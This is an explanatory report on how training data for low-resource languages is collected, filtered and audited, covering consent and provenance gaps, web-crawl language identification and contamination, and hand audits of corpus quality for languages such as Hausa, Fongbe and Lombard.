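# Consent and provenance in training data for low-resource languages

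## Low-resource languages and where their training data comes from

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech that developers can use for training, however many people speak it. Developers usually train a language model, a mathematical function that learns from large amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Chatbots, translation services and content filters all run on such models. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on Nigerian languages, counts 7,170 languages in the world and classes over 90% of them as low-resource.

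For low-resource languages, developers use whatever material they can find, mostly web pages, Wikipedia, Bible translations, machine translations, and recordings by volunteers or paid speakers. This material often lacks provenance, a record of who produced it, where, when, how and under what terms. The people who wrote or spoke it often haven't consented to its use.

A corpus is a collection of text or speech assembled to train or test a model. Pretraining is a model's first, large training run, on general text, and fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy nonprofit, gives the example of a developer who makes a spam filter by fine-tuning someone else's pretrained model on emails marked as spam or not spam. Google pretrained BERT in 2018 on 2.5 billion words of English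 Wikipedia and 800 million words of books. GPT-3, two years later, was pretrained on half a trillion words, mostly English.

Text on that scale comes from the web, much of it from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), a report from the University of Pretoria lab Data Science for Social Impact, puts the share in African languages at 0.057%, a record high. The true share may be somewhat larger, because the software that labels each page's language recognises only 28 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

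### Many speakers, little data

Hausa has 80 to 100 million speakers, mainly in Nigeria and Niger. In *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe*, Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026) searched dataset platforms, research papers and websites and catalogued about 7 million words of Hausa text. The English Wikipedia text used to train BERT was about 350 times larger. The Hausa total is rough, because it leaves out the big web crawls and the figures in the survey's own breakdown add up to nearer 4 million, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

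A language spoken in a small, rich country can have more web data than one with far more speakers. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 speakers and Panjabi well over 100 million, but Icelandic made up 0.0415% of pages in the September 2025 crawl and Panjabi 0.0074%, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). Worldwide, the thousands of languages at the lowest level in Nicholas and Bhatia's table of resource levels have about 1.1 billion speakers in total, as many as English.

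Text in low-resource languages is scarce partly because institutions often use other languages. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that English or French remains the language of courts, schools and parliament in many former colonies, so fewer documents are written in the languages most people use at home. Many languages have no standard written form at all. Hausa has comparatively more text available because the BBC, Voice of America and Deutsche Welle all publish news in it.

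Researchers also disagree about what counts as low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analyses 150 papers that use the label. Their definitions drew on politics and money, people and devices, artefacts such as data and software, and how much say speakers have in what developers build. Data was the most common criterion, but the kind of shortage varied. A shortage of labelled examples came up most often, at 39.8%, compared with 6.9% for a shortage of online text.

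The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Some researchers go by parallel data, meaning sentences paired with their translations. By that measure, Fongbe, a language of Benin with about 2 million speakers, ranks above Hausa. Adjovi and colleagues count roughly 195,000 French–Fongbe pairs and some 50,000 English–Hausa pairs. But Fongbe has only 170,000 words of running text, about one-fortieth as much as Hausa.

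### Who produced the data, and who was asked

Crawled web pages supply most of the volume. Journalists, shopkeepers, bloggers and forum users wrote them for people to read. Only the site's owner has a say in crawling, through a file called robots.txt that lists the parts of the site crawlers should leave alone. Common Crawl follows these files and honours requests for removal. But *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) explains that the file can only allow or refuse crawling, and that nothing enforces it. People who post on someone else's site have no control over its robots.txt. That matters in small languages, where a few sites can dominate the data. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish model, reports that the discussion forum Ivelt is the most frequent source in the Yiddish part of mC4, a large Google corpus drawn from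 Common Crawl.

Wikipedia's volunteer writers accept an open licence each time they save an edit. They have therefore agreed to reuse in general, though nobody asked them about training models. They are a narrow group, and Nicholas and Bhatia cite studies showing that few of them are women. Volunteers contribute little to some editions. A single bot produced most of the articles in Cebuano and Waray, two languages of the Philippines.

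Religious texts are the work of missionaries, churches and the translators they employed. For many languages, these texts and Wikipedia are nearly all the text available. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus built from Common Crawl that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites. People seeking permission to use such text ask the publisher, which may refuse. Nearly four-fifths of the Fongbe words in Adjovi and colleagues' catalogue come from JW.org, the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose terms forbid machine learning. Speech data also draws on religious texts, and the largest open Hausa speech set is 86.6 hours of one speaker reading the Bible.

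Some developers avoid scripture on principle. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) describes a project on Indigenous languages that left out the Bible because the spread of Christianity was part of colonial history. The project used other written works, with the agreement of every author.

Machine translation produces text that no speaker wrote. Crawlers collect some of it from websites where it is unmarked, and developers make some of it on purpose. A common example is Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model and others have since translated into many languages. The relevant terms for such data are often those of the company that owns the model used to generate it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil model, sets a rule against training on replies written by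 leading commercial models, but the model was trained on an entire Tamil translation of Alpaca in a stage before fine-tuning.

Developers now also prompt models to write new text directly in a low-resource language. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) does this for Hausa and Fongbe, and acknowledges that the models learned from data that language communities contributed "often without explicit consent". Generated text can therefore derive from data used without explicit consent.

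Crowdsourcing means gathering data from many volunteers or paid contributors through a platform that someone else designed. Contributors to Mozilla's Common Voice, for example, read sentences aloud into a website, and the dataset includes about ten hours of checked Hausa recordings. They knowingly agree to contribute. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes a platform, All Voices, whose contributors explicitly consent to dataset creation, model training and open distribution, and can withdraw. On both platforms, however, contributors can only accept or refuse the terms that the owners wrote.

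In community-led collection, speakers of the language set the aims, methods and terms, as members of Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, have done for translation data. Speakers' decisions can make a corpus much smaller. Researchers working on Kanien'kéha (Mohawk) had 24 hours of recordings, but only 3.46 hours remained after community members told them that using the voices of people who had died would be inappropriate. Other collection is only partly community-led. In the Pretoria lab's campaign for the crawl figures above, 85 contributors in 19 countries nominated 700 web addresses in 34 languages for Common Crawl to visit, but a person who nominates a news site cannot give permission on behalf of its reporters.

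### One sentence, from a blog to a model

Suppose a farmer named Amina, who lives near Kano, keeps a blog in Hausa. One July she writes, *Bana damina ta makara, sai muka yi shuka sau biyu* ("The rains were late this year, so we planted twice"). Her name and the date are at the top of the page, and at the bottom she asks readers to write to her before reprinting her posts. Amina and her sentence are invented, but the steps that follow are the ones used to build real corpora.

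A blogging company hosts Amina's page and controls its robots.txt, which allows crawlers. Her request is a line of Hausa prose that no crawler acts on, so her terms are lost before anyone copies the text.

Common Crawl then saves the raw page with its address and the time of the visit. The archive keeps little other information, so her name and her request remain only as text somewhere on the page. Another website has copied the post without her name, and the archive holds that copy too.

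A corpus builder next runs software that extracts the main text from each page's code and discards menus, margins and footers. This step can remove both the author's name and the notice. A language detector then labels the remaining text. If it labels the page as Arabic, a mistake the Pretoria lab gives as an example for Hausa, people looking for Hausa text won't find the sentence.

The next step is to remove duplicates. Penedo and colleagues' software groups near-identical documents, keeps one from each group and records how many documents the group contained. If it keeps a copy instead of the original, the remaining URL points to the wrong site and the text's source is lost.

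The builder publishes the corpus under an open licence. It covers the builder's rights in the collection and cannot grant rights that belong to Amina, but a hurried user may take it as permission to use everything in the corpus. Other people then merge the corpus into larger ones and lose details each time they repackage it.

In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced nearly 4,000 public datasets back to their sources. The datasets' own licences restricted 21% of the text to non-commercial use, but 99.8% of it was covered by such a restriction on at least one underlying source. The text in this audit was mostly for fine-tuning, and many of the restrictions came from the terms of commercial models, so the 99.8% figure is weak evidence about Hausa blogs in particular. The audit does show that a dataset's licence can be much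 less restrictive than the terms of its sources.

In the last step, pretraining, each sentence slightly adjusts the model's numerical parameters, but the finished model contains no record of whose sentences caused which adjustments. If Amina now asks the developer to remove her sentence, the developer can delete it from the corpus, but methods for removing it from the trained model are unreliable. When someone prompts that model for Hausa sentences about farming and publishes the output as a new corpus, a phrase much like hers may reappear with the model listed as its source.

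### The provenance gap and the consent gap

The provenance gap is the missing part of the record about a text or recording, such as the contributor's name, address and terms. The consent gap is the use of text or speech for training without permission from the people who produced it, or from their community where its permission is due. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

If the corpus builder had kept Amina's name, her address, the date and a copy of her notice, there would be no provenance gap, but still nobody would have written to her. Part of the Yiddish corpus is close to this. *MameLoshnLM* accounts for its sources with some care: more than 82% of the training text falls under agreements with institutions, open or public-domain licences, or the sources' own terms. For the public web text in the remainder, the paper relies on fair use, the American doctrine that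 allows some copying without the owner's permission. The developers did not have permission from the people who posted on the forums, even if the fair use argument holds and they did not need it.

A storyteller might have let a linguist tape her in 1994 and signed a form that allowed teaching and research but not sale. If the tape went to an archive and a student digitised it, a file called tape_07 could end up in a speech dataset while the form stayed in a drawer or was thrown away. Nobody who opened the file could then tell whose voice it was or what she had agreed to.

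This second case is also made up, but real recordings come with the same kind of limits. *Hybrid Neural-LLM Pipeline for Morphological Glossing in Endangered Language Documentation* (2026) uses recordings of Tuvan speakers who gave informed consent under agreements that restrict sharing, so it publishes only summary statistics and anonymised examples. A copy of those recordings without the agreements would look free to use. The paper also does not claim consent from Tuvan speakers as a whole. Collective consent, which a community gives through its own procedures, is in addition to the agreements individuals sign.

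Tracing a dataset's sources can narrow a provenance gap. In the audit of nearly 4,000 datasets, researchers did this by following chains of code repositories, websites and papers back to the start. Tracing cannot fill a consent gap, because someone has to ask for consent, but asking depends on a record of whom to contact. A developer with Amina's address can write to her, while the developer holding tape_07 has nobody to write to and no way to show that the storyteller ever agreed.

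## Collecting text from the web and identifying its language

Almost nobody reads the pages that go into a web corpus, so an error in any of the programs that process them can remove much of a small language's text or fill its corpus with pages in another language. FineWeb2 is a good corpus for tracing such errors because Penedo and colleagues trained small models on the output of each main processing step and published the models' scores.

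### From crawl to plain text

FineWeb2 draws on 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, from the summer of 2013 to April 2024. The team removed sites on a blocklist of adult addresses and extracted the text with an open-source program called trafilatura. They had already built an English corpus, FineWeb, from the same archive, so FineWeb2 starts from the documents that FineWeb's language filter rejected, about 60% of the total. That filter accepted a page as English at 65% confidence, so any page in Nigerian Pidgin that met this threshold never reached FineWeb2.

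### Guessing the language

Language identification tools fast enough for billions of pages mostly count short runs of letters and compare the counts with those from sample text in each language. A tool can only assign the labels it has, so text in a language without a label is either discarded or labeled as a related language.

Penedo and colleagues compared two language identification tools, one that covers 176 languages and a newer one, GlotLID, that covers about 1,880. For each of nine test languages, they trained a separate model on each tool's selection of text. GlotLID's text produced better models for languages with plenty of data and slightly worse ones for languages with little. They still chose GlotLID, because the older tool has no label for most small languages.

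Each label comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Older corpora used one cut-off for every language, such as 0.7 for mC4. Scores run lower in some languages than in others, especially where a close relative confuses the tool, so FineWeb2 sets a separate cut-off for each language:

cut-off = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

For each label, the rule sets a cut-off at the median (middle) document score minus one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread), and discards documents that score below it. The cut-off is never above 0.9 or below 0.3. If the median is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the cut-off is 0.85. If the median is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.25, the result is 0.20, which the rule raises to 0.3.

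Swahili's cut-off was set at that lower limit, which discards 64% of the documents labelled Swahili. The model trained on the rest scored 10.9%, against 8.8% with no cut-off, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The scores are noisy. Removing 5% of the data gave 9.7% and removing 10% gave 8.7%. The rule's value fell within or very close to the best-scoring range for seven of the nine languages, but not for Chinese and Hindi. Swahili and Telugu had the least data of the nine, yet each has over a million documents in FineWeb2. Applying the rule to nearly all the other languages in the corpus is an extrapolation.

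### Removing copies and junk

To find copies, the software turns each document's five-word sequences into 14 groups of eight numbers and treats two documents as copies if any group matches exactly. In theory, it matches about 92% of pairs that share 80% of their sequences and about 5% of pairs that share half.

Filters then remove documents that have fewer than 50 words, consist largely of symbols or bullet points, are repetitive, or contain fewer than two of the language's most common words. They would remove Amina's post about the late rains if it had fewer than 50 words. Some cut-offs have to vary by language because features such as average word length differ. The team trained 207 small models to compare ways of setting these cut-offs, and chose to use statistics from each language's Wikipedia for two of the three groups of filters.

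The last step puts some copies back. Pages that appear only once or a great many times failed the filters more often than those in between, so the software repeats documents from the best range up to ten times. In French, the test score was 18.3% after language identification, 18.0% after removing copies, 21.9% after filtering and 23.6% after this repetition, so filtering produced most of the gain.

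The common-word filter almost failed for small languages. Language identification labeled two terabytes of text as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana with about a million speakers. Most of that text was English and German, but the filter removed very little of it because the list of common Dagbani words was full of English ones. The team had drawn the list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors paste in English articles to translate later. After the team cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the filter removed more than 99% of the text labeled as Dagbani. Developers also train language identification tools on Wikipedia, which may be why the tool mislabeled English as Dagbani.

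### Why small languages suffer most

Suppose a crawl contains a billion pages, 10,000 of them in a small language. A language identification tool finds 95% of those and mislabels 0.01% of the rest as that language. It collects 9,500 correct pages and about 100,000 incorrect ones, so under 9% of the resulting corpus is in the language.

The general formula uses x for the true share of pages in the language, r for the share of those that the tool finds, and f for the share of all other pages that it wrongly labels:

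share of the corpus that is right = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

| Pages truly in the language | Other pages wrongly labelled | Right pages collected | Wrong pages collected | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9,500 | 100,000 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 9,500 | 10,000 | 48.7% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.01% | 9,500,000 | 99,000 | 99.0% |

Finding all 10,000 pages instead of 95% of them would raise the share of correct pages to only 9.1%. The share depends mainly on how often the tool mislabels pages in other languages, which is hard to see in an ordinary test. On a test set with 10,000 pages in the language and 10,000 in others, the same tool would collect 9,500 correct pages and one wrong one, and seem nearly perfect.

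Real errors are concentrated in small languages that resemble big ones, unlike the evenly spread errors in the example. For *HPLT 3.0*, a corpus from a European research consortium, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had speakers check samples by hand and estimated that 66–75% of the Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. The estimate was 19–31% for Asturian, which resembles Spanish, and 4–11% for Yoruba.

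### Word lists for small languages

Penedo and colleagues added a step for small languages only. For each language, they listed words that rarely occur in any other, meaning that more than 85% of a word's occurrences, across sample text in all the languages, are in that one. A word that occurs 900 times in Hausa and 50 times elsewhere has about 95% of its occurrences in Hausa, so it goes on the Hausa list. They treated a document with none of the listed words as contamination.

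In samples of 10,000 documents per language, most of some 1,900 languages had very little contamination by this measure, but about a third had more than 10%. Contamination was much lower than in the worked example, probably because the confidence cut-off and the common-word filter had already removed many wrong pages, and because few pages are mislabelled as languages with a distinctive script or spelling.

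For languages over the 10% line, the team deleted the documents without listed words. The lists were too short for some languages, including Nigerian Pidgin, so the software spared pages whose address contained a clue such as "naija" or ".ng". Native speakers then labelled 2,000 documents in each of three languages to test the result:

| Language | In the language before the filter | In the language after it | Right documents kept |
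|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The filter worked for Bavarian, but nearly three-quarters of the Gilaki corpus is still not Gilaki. Speakers accepted only 35 of the 2,000 Moroccan Arabic documents, so the filter should have removed 1,965, but it removed about 1,250. It keeps any document that contains at least one listed word, and written Moroccan Arabic shares many words with other varieties of Arabic. The finding that contamination exceeds 10% in a third of languages may well understate the problem for languages with close relatives.

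Users of the corpus often take its labels as given. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) ranks Moroccan Arabic first among African languages by amount of text in FineWeb2, which lists 2.4 million documents under that label. If 4% of them are right, the true count is nearer 100,000, far below Afrikaans with 2 million and Swahili with 1.2 million. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), which describes a set of models for African languages, reports 3.29 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Moroccan Arabic in FineWeb2 and allots about 1.07 billion to training. At the same rate, perhaps 45 million of those are Moroccan Arabic. Both estimates are rough because they rest on the few dozen documents that speakers accepted, but they would have to be off by an enormous amount for the label to be reliable.

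### What is left, and how good it is

The finished corpus covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 1,226 of them have more than 100 documents, and 203 have at least 10,000. Bible and Wikipedia pages make up most of the text in 70% of the combinations, and the Bible usually supplies the larger part.

Some of that is due to a scarcity of other text, and some is probably due to the tool. For many languages, the only clean text available to GlotLID's developers was scripture, so GlotLID recognises those languages best in scripture and may miss a football forum. The word lists come from GlotLID's own training data and are also skewed towards scripture. Oepen and colleagues used a different tool, OpenLID, and still found that Bible sites supplied over half the documents in up to 25 of their nearly 200 languages, especially African ones. That points to real scarcity, though a direct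 comparison is impossible because their dataset, HPLT 3.0, leaves out most of the smallest languages.

To compare FineWeb2 with other corpora, Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.46 billion parameters in 14 languages, changing only the data. They had not used five of these languages to design the pipeline. FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages. In Indonesian, it scored 20.3%, compared with 22.4% for HPLT 2.0. In some languages it also did worse than corpora that experts, often native speakers, had tuned for that one language, and Penedo and colleagues accept that such hand-made pipelines can still beat their automatic one.

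FineWeb2 did less well in a newer comparison by Oepen and colleagues, who trained models of 2.15 billion parameters on four corpora in seven European languages. MADLAD-400, a Google corpus from 2023 and the smallest of the four, came first. HPLT 3.0 came second, and HPLT 2.0 and FineWeb2 roughly tied behind it. The FineWeb2 and HPLT teams were each testing their own corpus on tasks they had picked. The result for MADLAD-400 is more believable because neither team had a stake in it.

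These studies offer little evidence about small languages. Oepen and colleagues had to drop Basque and Galician because scores in those languages did not rise steadily during training, and Penedo and colleagues tested no language smaller than Swahili and Telugu. Nobody has measured whether the pipeline helps a language whose corpus consists of 80 Bible chapters.

### CommonLID, a test on real web text

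Developers usually test language identification on clean text, such as professional translations, but web text is messier. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) built a test from web text. They gathered up to 6,000 documents per language that three existing tools had found in two Common Crawl snapshots, and up to 4,000 more from MADLAD-400. More than 80 volunteers, mostly language technology researchers, highlighted the text in languages they speak. Many did so at online events, including one for African languages, described by Ortiz Suarez, that Common Crawl and its partners ran with Masakhane in June 2025. Anyone who labelled 100 documents could become a co-author of the paper, but the people who wrote the documents were not offered co-authorship.

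The test has 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties. Uzbek has 43,189 lines and Hausa 16,455, while Zulu has four and Nigerian Pidgin two. Two or more people labelled 12.9% of the lines. Leaving aside stray English phrases, they disagreed on 2.3% of these lines, mostly about which kind of Arabic a line was in.

The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a language's lines that a tool finds with the share of the tool's labels for that language that are right. Each language counts equally, whatever its size. FLORES+ is a common test made of professional translations.

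| Tool | FLORES+, languages the tool covers | CommonLID, all languages | CommonLID, languages the tool covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 60.4 | 68.6 (96 languages) |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 49.5 | 79.3 (68) |
| fastText | 92.2 | 49.3 | 72.6 (74) |
| OpenLID | 90.4 | 47.4 | 68.0 (76) |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 46.4 | 57.8 (86) |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 39.3 | 61.3 (70) |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 34.3 | 66.2 (55) |
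| AfroLID | 67.9 | 9.2 | 43.5 (23) |

Every tool did worse in the last column than on the clean translations. The scores in that column can't be used to rank the tools, because each tool covers a different set of languages. The most striking case is AfroLID, a tool for 517 African languages and varieties. In *AfroLID* (2022), Adebara, Elmadany and colleagues reported a score of 95.89 on their own test, but the tool scored 43.5 on the 23 languages it shares with CommonLID.

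Some of the drop comes from the test itself. Thirty-one of the 109 varieties have 100 lines or fewer, and Zulu's four lines count as much as Hausa's 16,455. The matching software could also treat "Malay" and "Standard Malay" as different answers. But GlotLID also made many clear mistakes. It labelled an English list of football tags as Banjar, a language of Borneo, a French line about Calvin Klein as Northern Sotho, and an Uzbek page of birthday text messages as Hausa. Short lines full of names are common on the web, and each of these errors puts a page in the wrong language into a small language's corpus.

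Across the study's six test sets combined, GlotLID wrongly assigned an average of 0.006% of text in other languages to each of 1,351 languages. At that rate, about 14% of the corpus in the worked example would be in the right language, instead of 9%. The example's rate of 0.01% is therefore realistic, even for the best of the tools.

General-purpose chatbots did worse than the specialised tools on African languages. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6. Data Science for Social Impact cites that 24-point gap as a result on CommonLID, but it comes from a pooled sample of all six test sets. Existing tools had already picked out CommonLID's documents, so a language that no tool recognises had little chance of being included. At some of the labelling events, volunteers ran out of documents in their own language.

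### Sending the crawler to new places

Language identification tools can only label pages that a crawler has visited. Common Crawl covers only part of the web each month, starting from a list of sites, called seeds, and following links outward. In late 2024, it began asking speakers of languages other than English to add sites to the list. By September 2025, 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses, according to Common Crawl.

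The seed domains from which a crawl starts also need checking. Researchers in Qatar donated 30,000 Arabic domains after ten native speakers had spent about four months rating them. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes how its staff cut the list to 18,200. The staff dropped sites that the raters or GPT-4o had judged poor. Of the 8,772 sites they could look up in recent crawls, 801 no longer showed any Arabic. The Qatari researchers had drawn their list from old Common Crawl archives, so it mostly leads the crawler back to sites it has already visited.

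The AfirkaLLM campaign relied on volunteers who knew the sites, and they nominated 700 web addresses in 34 African languages. Data Science for Social Impact, the lab that runs the campaign, reports that the late 2025 crawl collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains. The lab credits the campaign with a 38-fold expansion in African domains and 343,000 additional African-language pages. Pages in Setswana rose by 279% from the previous crawl, in Sango by 259% and in Luganda by 160%.

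The 700 addresses could have caused the whole increase, which comes to 490 pages for each address, since a single news site can hold thousands. But the lab compares one crawl with the one before it, and Common Crawl was also adding thousands of other seeds, some perhaps in the same languages. Each monthly crawl also takes in a different selection of pages. Common Crawl's published counts describe each crawl without modelling how it samples the web, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), so it is hard to tell a real increase from ordinary variation. The page count for a language with few pages can triple when the crawler happens to go deeper into one site.

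The 38-fold figure is hard to interpret. It implies a starting point of about 410 domains, which is far too few for all the African websites in an earlier crawl. The lab may be comparing the 15,561 domains with the number that volunteers nominated, in which case the figure measures how much the crawl expanded beyond its seeds. Most of what the crawler found on the 15,561 domains was not in African languages. Even if all 343,000 extra pages came from those domains, they would be 1.2% of the 28.75 million.

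The counts also depend on CLD2, the tool Common Crawl has used to label pages since August 2018, as Common Crawl engineer Thom Vaughan notes. The growth can look larger than it is when CLD2 mislabels pages, and smaller when it doesn't recognize a language. Common Crawl's labels cover 28 African languages and volunteers nominated sites in 34, so the counts could not show an increase in at least six of the 34.

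Seeding probably explains much of the jump in languages such as Setswana and Sango, where a few new sites could multiply the total, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate how much. Anyone with the 700 addresses could easily run a better test with Common Crawl's index, which lists the address and language of every page. They could count the pages from those sites before and after seeding, and compare growth in the nominated languages with growth in the others.

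The gain for an actual corpus was smaller. The lab shortlisted 892,000 pages from the crawl and kept the 109,062 that AfroLID and GlotLID both placed in the same African language. Many of the rejected pages may have been in other languages, but given AfroLID's results on CommonLID, some were surely African-language text that one tool misidentified.

Those 109,062 pages are less than 1% of the 16.5 million documents in AfirkaLLM's full collection. The lab took most of the rest from existing corpora, including FineWeb2, HPLT and MADLAD-400, so the collection includes any wrong labels in them that the lab did not catch. The collection has 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of it. Another 173 languages have under a million tokens each, with an average of roughly 100,000, and together make up 0.1% of the collection.

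## Checking the quality of a corpus by hand

The page and word counts published with a corpus mostly depend on the software that selected the text, so they don't measure how much of the text is usable. To measure that, people have to audit the corpus by reading a sample and labeling each item by a fixed scheme. The main result is the usable share, the fraction of the sample that is real, correct text in the stated language.

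In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) set out an auditing scheme that others have since reused. They recruited 51 volunteers from language technology research, who together were proficient in about 70 languages, and checked 205 corpora from five public datasets. Each corpus covered one language or one language pair.

### The procedure

The auditor draws 100 lines at random, or takes every line if the corpus has fewer. A line can range from one word to a short paragraph. For mC4, which stores whole documents, the team split the text into sentences and removed duplicates before sampling.

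One person then gives each line one of six labels. In the invented examples here, Amina's sentence about the late rains has ended up in an English–Hausa parallel corpus.

| English side | Hausa side | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The rains were late this year, so we planted twice | Bana damina ta makara, sai muka yi shuka sau biyu | Correct |
| Rainy season | Damina | Correct but short |
| Posted on 14 July | An wallafa ran 14 ga Yuli | Boilerplate |
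| The harvest was early this year, so we sold twice | Bana damina ta makara, sai muka yi shuka sau biyu | Wrong translation |
| The rains were late this year | Mvua zilichelewa mwaka huu (Swahili) | Wrong language |
| IMG_2207 | IMG_2207 >> | Not language |

A fragment of roughly five or more words counts as a correct sentence, and a line that contains only a person's name counts as "not language". Boilerplate is formulaic or automatically generated text that is technically correct but of little use for training. According to the instructions, it is often hard to distinguish from other correct text. The "wrong translation" label does not apply to corpora in a single language. Raters also flag offensive and pornographic lines.

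Kreutzer and colleagues told raters to be forgiving because they wanted an upper bound on quality. A translation passed if it conveyed most of the meaning. The team then added the correct, short and boilerplate lines together and called the total "correct".

Raters who did not know a language could usually find the page a line came from by pasting the line into a search engine, and the page's address or headline often gave the language. They could spot a bad translation when the numbers on the two sides differed. Checking a hundred lines took from under two minutes, for an English speaker reading good English, to two hours.

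### Results for 205 corpora

| Dataset | Corpora audited | No correct line in sample | Under half correct | Correct, macro average | Correct, micro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (parallel) | 65 | 7 | 44 | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl (parallel) | 21 | 0 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix (parallel) | 20 | 1 | 19 | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 7 | 11 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 0 | 9 | 72% | 93% |

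Of the 205 corpora, 87 were less than half correct, and 15 samples had no correct lines. Nine of those 15 corpora have fewer than 100 lines, so the volunteers read every line, and two of the nine have only one line. The largest of the 15, the CCAligned corpus for Arabic in Latin letters, has 5.6 million pairs, and 96% of the pairs in its sample were not language.

The two averages differ because they weight languages differently. Let p be the correct share in a language's sample, n the number of lines in its full corpus, and L the number of languages:

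macro average = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L) / L

micro average = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + n_Lp_L) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_L)

CCAligned pairs English web pages with their versions in other languages. It has 98.4 million pairs for Spanish, 88,441 for Wolof and 73,022 for Fula. Of the sampled pairs, 58% were correct for Spanish and none were correct for Wolof or Fula. For these three languages alone, the macro average, which weights each language equally, is 19%. The micro average, which weights each language by its number of pairs, is 58% because Wolof and Fula have so few.

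Across all 65 languages, the figures are 29% and 54%. A developer who draws pairs at random from the combined data can expect about 54% to be correct. For a developer who wants one particular small language, the 29% is a better guide, and that language's own sample is better still. Kreutzer and colleagues think the problems had gone unreported because the datasets' makers had mostly tested them on large languages.

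The 29% probably makes CCAligned look worse than it is for a typical language, because the team deliberately included at least the ten smallest corpora in each dataset. Small corpora tended to be worse, but a large corpus could also be bad. CCAligned's Tagalog corpus had 6.6 million pairs, of which only 13% were correct.

### Lombard in 2026

Lombard has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland, and no agreed spelling. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) used the same six labels to check 100 lines from every Lombard corpus they could find. They count only correct and short lines as usable, not boilerplate, so their usable shares follow a stricter standard than the "correct" figures above.

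NLLB, a corpus that Meta mined from the web for its translation models, lists 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs, but one pair in the sample of 100 was usable. In HPLT 3.0, the European corpus described earlier, the figure was 12. Much of the rest was in nearby languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. Oepen and colleagues had inspected HPLT 3.0 by hand, reading an average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages, but Lombard was not one of them.

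Glot500, a corpus built to cover some 500 languages, had the most usable lines of the large web collections, with 45. CulturaX, another multilingual web corpus, had 7. The other 93 CulturaX lines checked were boilerplate, almost all of it bot-written Wikipedia entries about towns and public transport stops.

Collections that people had written or checked did much better, though they are small. Every sampled line of FLORES+, a test set of professional translations, was usable, as were 99% to 100% of the lines in OLDI Seed, a set of about 6,000 translated sentences for training. GATITOS, a bilingual word list, was 93% usable. For volunteer translations of the video game Minecraft, the figure was only 72% to 73%, because many lines were still in Italian.

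### How much 100 lines can show

A different 100 lines from HPLT 3.0 might have contained 9 usable ones, or 16. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate how far a sample may be off:

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of lines read, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. About 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true share. For 12 usable lines in 100, the numerator is 0.1392 ± 0.0665 and the denominator is 1.0384, so the interval runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. Signoroni and Rychlý put the size of HPLT's Lombard section at 1,608,399 but don't say whether these are documents or lines. Between 113,000 and 319,000 of them are probably usable.

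| Lombard corpus | Size | Usable lines in 100 | 95% interval | Usable entries implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (with English) | 8,725,803 | 1 | 0.2–5.4% | 15,000–475,000 |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12 | 7.0–19.8% | 113,000–319,000 |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45 | 35.6–54.8% | 122,000–187,000 |
| WikiMatrix (with English) | 10,435 | 25 | 17.5–34.3% | 1,800–3,600 |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7 | 3.4–13.8% | 160–660 |

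HPLT 3.0 is nearly five times the size of Glot500, but their ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the samples which has more usable Lombard. The range for NLLB is too wide to be much use for planning. NLLB could have fewer usable pairs than a good volunteer project would write in a year or two, or more than all the others together.

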